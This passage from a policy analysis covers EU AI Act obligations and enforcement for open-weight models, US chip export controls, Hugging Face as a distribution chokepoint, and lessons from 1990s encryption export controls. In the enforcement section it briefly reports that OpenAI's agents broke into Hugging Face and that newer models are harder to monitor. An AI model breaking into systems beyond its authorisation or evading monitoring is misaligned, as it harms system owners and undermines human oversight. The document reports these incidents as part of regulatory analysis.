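Mistral does not appear to have said whether it has notified the Commission. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so an assessor should look there first. The unnamed state authorities that tested the preview may or may not have included the AI Office.

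**Falcon 180B** fails the second step because of its hosting limit. Its four banned uses might be acceptable as safety restrictions. Article 111(3) gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By then TII should appoint a representative in the EU, write the documentation and publish a summary of the training content. It doesn't have to retrain the model. A Falcon model with the same use policy but no hosting limit could qualify for the exemption, and TII would then need only the copyright policy and the summary.

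**Command A** fails the licence test because its terms bar commercial use. With 111 billion weights, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 15 trillion training tokens. Other developers have trained models on that many, so outsiders can't rule out that Command A is a systemic-risk model. Cohere's later Command A+ passes the licence test because it is released under Apache 2.0.

A non-commercial licence can also help a developer argue that the Act doesn't apply. BharatGen, for example, published Param2 under such a licence with Indian government money, and could say that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. The Commission raised its proposed compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP partly because the earlier figure would have included research models from universities and non-profits. Cohere would have trouble making this argument because it also sells the model it releases under a non-commercial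 licence.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a ready-made way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but under the guidelines signatories can expect more trust and possibly lower fines, while other developers can expect more questions.

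More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Domyn. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. TII and the Korean developers were not on the list of signatories.

The safety chapter requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The developer must assess four named risks, including people losing control of the model, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer doesn't always have to publish the framework, so Mistral could have given the AI Office one that the public hasn't seen.

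The developer's duty under the Code to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them. This is logical, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on the decision to publish.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require the developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

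The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which is 0.5% of what Mistral raised in September. TII gives its models away, so the same limit probably applies to it. The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from Abu Dhabi.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

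After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes her as saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

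*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release, while the guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. The answer matters for tool-only rules because it affects whether the Commission can act before a developer publishes weights, while a recall order would still work.

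The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or recalled a model. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the incidents and on reports that new models are harder to monitor.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the open-source exemption for models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated copy of the current law, marks no change to that article. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems but mentions none for general-purpose models. An assessor should still check the current wording of Articles 51, 52 and 55.

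### Too weak or too heavy?

Safety campaigners think the Commission relies too much on what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. The concern seems justified in a case like Large 4, where the developer's own count of its compute determines which rules apply.

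Staffing is another weakness. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

The Commission can answer that its powers are only months old and that it has other sources of information. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

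Developers complain of the opposite problem. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The same month, Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, although Mistral signed the Code. The Commission can reply that the Code is optional and that the developer of a free and open model below the systemic-risk level has only two of the Act's documentation duties.

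That reply doesn't help the developer of an open systemic-risk model, who must reduce risks throughout the model's life but can't update other people's copies. The Act sets no separate duties for such a developer.

### Whether the Act sets a ceiling

The Act sets no ceiling on a model's capability or autonomy. A developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model has more duties, but it doesn't need permission to train the model or publish the weights. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, however advanced the system is. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, but the Omnibus delayed this requirement until at least December 2027.

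The nearest thing to a ceiling is the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a particular model. The Commission could use it against an autonomous model whose developer had failed to reduce a serious risk, but it would have to justify each case and act before the weights were released. The Code also requires a developer to stop if it finds the risks unacceptable, but the developer sets the criteria.

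The law therefore permits a developer in France or Germany to make a release that tool-only rules would forbid, provided the developer meets its duties and the Commission doesn't intervene. Turning the Act into a tool-only law would take several changes, and the Commission could make only some of them alone.

| What tool-only rules would need | What the Act has now | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
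| A forbidden class of models | Extra duties for systemic-risk models | Parliament and Council |
| Approval before training or release | Notification | Parliament and Council |
| A fixed limit on capability | A standard that rises with the most advanced models | Parliament and Council |
| A test for autonomy | One factor in designating a model | Commission, by delegated act |
| A lower compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Commission, by delegated act |
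| Counting a teacher model's training | Left out of the total | Commission, by revising its guidelines |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law, and Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block it. The Commission could use one to bring more autonomous models under the Article 55 duties, but not to ban them.

Legislators can add a ban quickly when they agree on it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and by 2 December 2026 the Act had a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A ban on general autonomous models would face much more opposition, because it could cover the agents that Mistral and its competitors already sell.

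## Judging how much control chip supply gives Washington

European law would let a developer publish a forbidden model, but the developer must first train it, and nearly every developer covered so far trains on American-designed chips. The United States could therefore try to prevent a release by withholding those chips. It has the legal power to do so, but this is much less effective against a developer who already owns enough of them.

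### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Mistral, Sarvam, the Korean teams and the Swiss developers of Apertus all depend on Nvidia chips. Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses chips from AMD, and IFM in Abu Dhabi works with Cerebras, but those companies are American too.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to France never enters the United States, so ordinary export law would miss it. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, the rule covers a foreign-made chip that passes two tests:

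1. The chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose major equipment is.
2. The chip is powerful enough. The usual cutoff is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes the first test, because designers use American software and factories use American machines. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and each of Mistral's newer chips about 40,000, so both easily pass the second test.

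The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can require a licence for a covered chip, but the chip doesn't automatically need one. BIS chooses which destinations or uses require a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power most widely in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for three tiers of countries.

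| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea | No licence if the buyer certified how it would use them | No licence if stored securely |
| Middle | Most others, including the UAE, India, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil | Licence, with approval expected up to a national quota | Licence, with refusal expected |
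| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Refusal expected | Refusal expected |

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of that period's high-end chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) adds that a country could double its quota by giving the United States security assurances. A single buyer could also get about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. The quota did not vary with a country's size, so India got the same as the Solomon Islands, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out.

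Data-centre companies that passed American vetting could import much more, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027. BIS set these allowances to keep each company's clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Mistral's 3,800 chips come to about 152 million TPP, a fifth of a middle-tier country's quota. As a French company in France, Mistral would have faced no quota. Its supplier wouldn't have had to send Mistral's certificate to BIS, because that requirement began at 253 million TPP.

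The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, under the classification number 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie. A second foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights trained abroad on covered chips. A closed French model trained on Nvidia hardware could need an American licence before its developer sent the weights to a customer in Brazil. The developer could still let that customer use the model online, because the rule put no new limits on remote access.

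Under BIS's rule, if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the compute spent generating that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the compute used to train it as well. *Keep the Future Human* would always count the compute used to train a teacher model, while the EU never counts it.

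### How the open-weight exemption worked

To find out whether the control covered a model, a developer could work through four steps:

1. **Are the weights published?** If so, the control didn't apply, however much compute the training took. Export law treats something as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, so a licence that banned redistribution might not have qualified.
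2. **Did training take less than 10^26 FLOP?** If so, even a closed model was free of the control.
3. **Did the developer start from a published model?** The new version was free unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a quarter of the amount in step 4.
4. **Did training take less compute than it would take to match the best published model?** If so, the closed model was free too. BIS based this amount on the most efficient published training methods.

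The last step let open releases loosen the control on closed models. If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence, and the allowance for extra training on a published model would rise from 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit could only go up, because the rule did not allow better algorithms to lower it. A large but weak open model would not have raised it much, since BIS looked at the compute needed to match a model's capability rather than the compute its developer had used.

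Suppose a French company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia chips while the limit was still 10^26. Mistral's current cluster would take about 20 months to do such a run.

| What the company does | Would it need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone, including people in China | No |
| Keeps the weights and sells access online | No |
| Sends the closed weights to a German bank with secure storage | No, under the exception for allies |
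| Sends the closed weights to a Brazilian bank | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| Publishes the model, then gives the Brazilian bank a private version with 10^25 FLOP of extra training | No |

A rule like this would let a company release its model publicly but not sell a private copy to, say, a Brazilian bank. That would give a company like Mistral, whose business includes selling weights under contract, a reason to publish them.

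BIS made the exemption because no known open model had yet used more than 10^26 FLOP, and because it judged that open models' benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks "for now". It also reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. That makes sense for a rule against theft and diversion, but a tool-only regime would need the opposite approach, because under this exemption an open model released in Paris could have freed American developers from a control their own government had imposed.

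### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but Commerce announced two days earlier that it wouldn't enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement.

The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the old rule was still legally in effect. It also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have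 submitted to Congress.

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the quotas and the control on model weights. Washington gave up its standing control on closed weights, although it had restricted two of Anthropic's models by a separate directive that June. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

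### What replaced it

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS designated all five as having an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there might end up with Chinese users. American-owned buyers in those countries don't need the licence, but their suppliers must report the shipments. The rule also restored older licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

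These requirements will probably have little effect on AI Singapore, Typhoon's developers in Thailand or Maritaca in Brazil. They mostly adapt other developers' models, which takes few chips, and they can rent those chips from American cloud companies. Chip exports to France, South Korea, Japan, Canada and India generally need no licence.

The rule's other main change concerns renting chips. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already made clear that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to receive chips, but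 this requirement did not cover companies that only rented them.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, or 300 of Mistral's chips. Mistral also rents out computing power, so the limit could affect its sales to Chinese customers, but it doesn't affect Mistral's own training.

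The remote-access control could serve as a model for enforcing a tool-only regime. BIS could base the rule on what the chips are for instead of where the customer is based, and require a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will train a forbidden model. The current control also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten to withhold future shipments, but it can't switch off chips that have already been delivered.

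American policy has also been unstable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A developer who can't predict the next rule has good reason to buy chips early, which weakens later controls.

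### The UAE's chip agreements

Washington has more influence over Abu Dhabi than over Paris, because the UAE's large chip purchases need American approval. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a partnership that included a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

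The approvals that followed were smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. G42's full allowance would total about 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice the quota that the Diffusion Rule set for the entire UAE. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips could complete about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 90 times the estimate for K2 Horizon's flagship. The approval didn't commit G42 to lend IFM any of the chips, though the two have worked together.

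In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones to keep the technology from being diverted. Commerce also required G42 and Humain to meet strict security and reporting standards. None of the published terms seems to restrict what Emirati laboratories may release, and IFM published K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon after the approval.

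If Washington wanted to stop a model release in Abu Dhabi, it could make the next chip export licence conditional on cancelling the release. The UAE government funds both of the country's main laboratories and wants several hundred thousand more chips, so it would have a lot to lose by refusing.

### What refusing chips would achieve

Chip exports to France need no licence at present, so Washington would first have to create a requirement. The quickest way to target a single developer would be the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence for American goods. Mistral would still have its 3,800 chips, which at 40% utilisation can complete about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. How much cutting off supply would achieve therefore depends on the compute threshold the rules set.

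| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Time on Mistral's present cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 80 | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (ControlAI's licence) | 800 | 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP (the old control on closed weights) | 8,000 | 10 months |
| 10^27 FLOP (*Keep the Future Human*) | 80,000 | Over 8 years |

Washington can't enforce MIRI's limit by cutting off new chips, because universities and mid-sized companies worldwide already own 80 H100s or more. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore place existing chips under inspection, which would need the host government's consent. A cutoff would work much better at the highest limit, since few organisations outside the United States and China own 80,000 H100s or the equivalent.

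Even there, the effect of a cutoff would wear off. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after two years Mistral could achieve with a year of computing on its present cluster what takes about 10^27 FLOP today. That progress might slow if American and Chinese laboratories stopped publishing research. Mistral's chips would also gradually fail, and Nvidia could refuse repairs and software updates. A cutoff would probably delay Mistral by a few years, which could be enough if governments used the time to bring France into the regime.

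Smuggling could shorten the delay. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Mistral's whole cluster has less than 3% as many chips. But Mistral has American investors, large corporate customers and a known address, so buying smuggled chips would be much harder for it than for an obscure company.

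### Substitutes and allied suppliers

No other supplier could soon replace the American companies. The most obvious alternative is Huawei, which makes Ascend chips. Its best chip in 2025 was rated at roughly three-quarters of an H100's speed, but an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 chips that year, and Chinese customers wanted them. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. If China joined a tool-only regime, it would presumably refuse to supply them too.

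South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design their own AI chips, though mainly for running models rather than training them. The start-ups and their manufacturers use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule could cover their more powerful chips. Europe has no comparable supplier of training chips.

American control also depends on allies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments can tighten a cutoff by joining it. The Dutch government, for instance, has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

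ASML and Samsung, both investors in Mistral, could not supply it with a training cluster if Washington cut off its chips, because ASML makes machines rather than chips and Samsung's chip factories rely on American equipment. But the Dutch and South Korean governments could threaten to slow the supply of parts or machines that American companies need. They would probably do so only in a severe dispute, because their own companies earn a lot from American customers. The threat is still more credible than any Abu Dhabi could make in return, and it would make Washington more cautious about cutting off an ally.

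### Hugging Face as a control point

Washington could also act when a developer tries to distribute the weights. Hugging Face has French founders but is an American company based in New York, so a US law against hosting forbidden models would bind it. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company. An assessor should check whether the sale has closed, although Hugging Face is under American jurisdiction either way. As its owner, Nvidia would have an extra reason to cooperate with Washington, because it needs export licences for many of its chip sales. It also benefits from open models, since people need chips to run them.

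Current export law gives BIS little basis for ordering Hugging Face to remove a model, because the law doesn't cover published weights. If Congress changed that, removal would make a model harder to find and break the many tools that download models from the site automatically, but it wouldn't stop a determined user. Alibaba runs a similar site in China called ModelScope, and Mistral released its first model in 2023 through a file-sharing link that needed no central host. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second home connection could download the 500-gigabyte compressed version of Large 4 in a little over an hour.

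A removal order would therefore have to come within hours of a release. Washington would have a better chance if the developer gave notice, as Mistral did by announcing Large 4's release more than three weeks ahead.

### Whether Washington has ever tied chips to closed weights

The United States appears never to have supplied chips on condition that the buyer keep its models closed. It came closest with the Diffusion Rule, which required vetted data-centre companies to get permission before training models covered by the weight control outside the top-tier countries. But these conditions ended with a clause stating that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

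Later conditions addressed other risks. In a Federal Register document in January 2026, BIS allowed some chip exports to China but capped shipments of each product at half the amount sold for use in the United States. It also required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American policy has meanwhile favoured open release. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models.

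BIS could probably write such a condition if the policy changed, because it already attaches detailed terms to licences. A buyer might have to promise to report its large training runs and not to publish any model trained on the chips with more than a set amount of compute. BIS could add these terms to Abu Dhabi's next licence. To impose them on Mistral, it would first have to require licences for chip exports to France, and by then the company might already have enough chips to train such a model.

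## Testing the foreign-availability argument on 1990s cryptography

Opponents of an export control often argue that it is pointless because foreign buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. This is called the foreign-availability argument, and its best-known test is the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s. From 1993 to 1999, software companies and researchers counted foreign encryption products to show that the controls weren't working, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of them. A tool-only regime would not necessarily fail the same way once foreign developers published comparable models, because the surveys proved less than their supporters thought and a frontier AI model is much harder to make than encryption software.

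### What Washington controlled

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study by a committee of outside experts, gives two reasons for these controls. The US government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, and licensing let officials examine products and influence their design.

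Banks could get strong encryption for financial transactions. From 1992, companies could also export ordinary software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise.

Each bit of a key is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no faster method has to try them one by one. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second.

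| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A billion such computers, each a billion times faster, would still need about 13 million years to try every 128-bit key. The 56-bit row is for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 and companies around the world copied. Finding a DES key by trial was out of reach for a student but not for a determined organisation. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found one in under three days.

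### A legal test that never applied to encryption

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the formal test. A company that wants the government to lift a national-security control has to show four things about the foreign product:

1. Buyers in the country concerned can actually get it.
2. It comes from a source outside American jurisdiction.
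3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable in function, technology, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

If the product passes, the Commerce Department lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must negotiate with the supplying governments to end the supply.

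Encryption companies never got such a ruling. While their products were on the munitions list, the State Department could ignore foreign competition. In November 1996 the president moved most encryption to Commerce's list, where the test would normally apply, but exempted encryption from it. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, found that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that arguing the facts in public would expose classified information. The surveys could therefore influence Congress and the public, but companies couldn't use them to win a legal case.

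### Four attempts to assess the foreign supply

In May 1993, Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American security company, began counting foreign cryptographic products for the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Walker (1993) told Congress in *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker* that the team had gathered product literature, trade articles and replies to online requests, and had telephoned suppliers where it could. By October it had found 264 products in 21 countries. Almost a third were British, and 123 of the 264 used DES. The team also ordered programs from Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, which arrived within days.

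Walker was president of TIS, which had lost sales because of the controls, and he called the DES programs first-rate. But when the National Research Council looked into the survey, TIS held physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed. A government official had already objected in July 1993 that the existence of foreign products proved little without evidence of their effect on the market. Walker replied that Commerce normally asked only whether foreign products existed. He was partly right that this was enough, since the legal test doesn't mention market share, but it does require comparable quality and sufficient supply.

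*Policy Options, Findings and Recommendations* (1996), a later part of the Council's study, explains that the government's own study followed a 1994 bill to ease controls on mass-market software. The bill failed, but the White House ordered Commerce and the National Security Agency (NSA) to assess the market. They finished in July 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products* reproduces the announcement, according to which the NSA had evaluated 28 foreign programs and found some less secure than advertised.

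This study did examine quality, but its sample was small and the NSA had an obvious interest in keeping the controls. The public version also left out some of the evidence, so outsiders couldn't check all of it. One finding supported the case against the controls: customers couldn't measure the strength of encryption, so they sometimes chose a foreign product labelled "DES" over an apparently weaker American one, even if the label was misleading.

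The National Research Council's committee took evidence from both sides and read the brochures and manuals that TIS had collected. It found some very weak designs. One British product accepted keys as short as one character and treated capital and small letters as the same, so a six-character key made of letters and digits had only about 2.2 billion possibilities. The MIT student's computer could have tried them all in 44 minutes. American products weren't necessarily better. The committee cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

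The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Most people wanted encryption built into the software they already used, which very few foreign companies offered, and the hundreds of separate security programs were a poor substitute. But major powers wrote their own ciphers, which the controls couldn't affect. Encryption was also uncommon inside the United States, where anyone could legally buy it, so the controls can't have been the only reason for its slow spread elsewhere.

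*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, updated the TIS survey. The team posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists and searched the web, and reported 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167, about a fifth, used methods stronger than DES. The team judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, based on those TIS and its successor had obtained over the years, but published no systematic test. An industry coalition, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the work. The total is 149 more than TIS's final count of 656 in December 1997, and the team concentrated on finding new products, so some of the older ones may no longer have been on sale.

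*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) credits the 1999 team with showing that the controls did nothing to reduce availability abroad. A count of foreign products can't show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. There might even have been fewer, since the controls shielded foreign companies from American competition.

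### How foreign companies gained

The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory panel that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that routed traffic from 40-bit American browsers through 128-bit encryption.

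TIS itself moved work abroad. It couldn't export its email encryption to the British defence ministry, so its British subsidiary hired local scientists to write a new version from the same public specifications.

The total loss to American companies is unknown. The National Research Council couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Hoffman and colleagues present the Israeli company Check Point as a strong competitor, but it made 45% of its sales in the United States, where export controls gave it no direct advantage.

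### Source code in print

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked officials whether a cryptography textbook containing complete programs needed an export licence. They said it did not, but ruled that a disk with the same programs did. Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program, used this distinction to publish its source code as books and ship them to Europe legally. In 1997 volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

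A large AI model is too big to export on paper. A trillion weights of half a byte each, printed as plain characters at 3,000 to a page, would fill more than 300 million pages. There is also no need to print them, because American export law doesn't cover published weights.

### The allies at Wassenaar

American controls would have worked better if other suppliers had matched them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries then coordinated their export controls, had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998, after two years of American diplomacy, they agreed to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits and other products above 56, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). (This bureau was the forerunner of the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

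This was a formal success for Washington, but each member still made its own licensing decisions, and the agreement left out public-domain software, so free programs could keep circulating. The allies also had different aims. France, which had long restricted encryption even at home, announced in January 1999 that it would allow 128-bit keys. That June the German government endorsed strong encryption for everyone, and it later helped pay for GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP.

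### Why the rules changed in January 2000

Under the new rules, companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review. Anyone could post free source code online after notifying the government. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* suggests that the 1999 count "arguably" led to the changes.

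The timing makes that doubtful as a full explanation. The number of known foreign products had been rising since 1993 without changing the government's position. As late as 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* called claims of widespread availability inaccurate, though it cited TIS's 656 foreign products in the same passage. Three other pressures had grown by then.

The first was lobbying. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the administration had used export rules to promote key recovery, a system that keeps a spare key for the police. Companies complained that this helped their foreign rivals. By 1999 more than half the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and the Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee had approved another. Neither bill became law, but the administration had reason to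 act before Congress did.

The courts were the second. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, and a judge in Ohio had ruled for the government in a similar case, so the government could still have won, but it risked losing the power to license source code at all.

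Electronic commerce probably mattered most. Shops and banks selling online across borders needed strong encryption, and their customers expected it in their browsers. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning had argued in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* that the growth of electronic commerce called for a new policy. Foreign availability made this pressure harder to resist, because a bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from Netscape could buy it from Brokat. But foreign availability seems to have done more to strengthen the other causes than to change policy by itself.

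### How far the comparison with AI holds

The largest difference between encryption software and frontier models is the cost of making them. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption from published descriptions, as TIS's British contractors did. The National Research Council noted that software needs less capital than traditional manufacturing, which makes foreign competitors more likely to appear. Making a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, nearly all designed by American companies, so governments have a way to slow foreign developers that they never had with encryption.

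Encryption and AI look much more alike once someone publishes the product. The Council's committee warned that one program taken abroad could become the source of unlimited copies, and the same is true of weights. Copied weights are harder to use, because encryption ran on any office computer, while even a compressed Mistral Large 4 needs four data-centre chips.

Encryption also reaches a point where more strength adds little practical benefit. Nobody can try every 128-bit key, so a well-made foreign product was as useful as any American one, even if it was years older. An AI model that is a year behind is noticeably worse. However, a tool-only regime with a fixed limit would make AI more like encryption, because a foreign model would only have to pass that limit.

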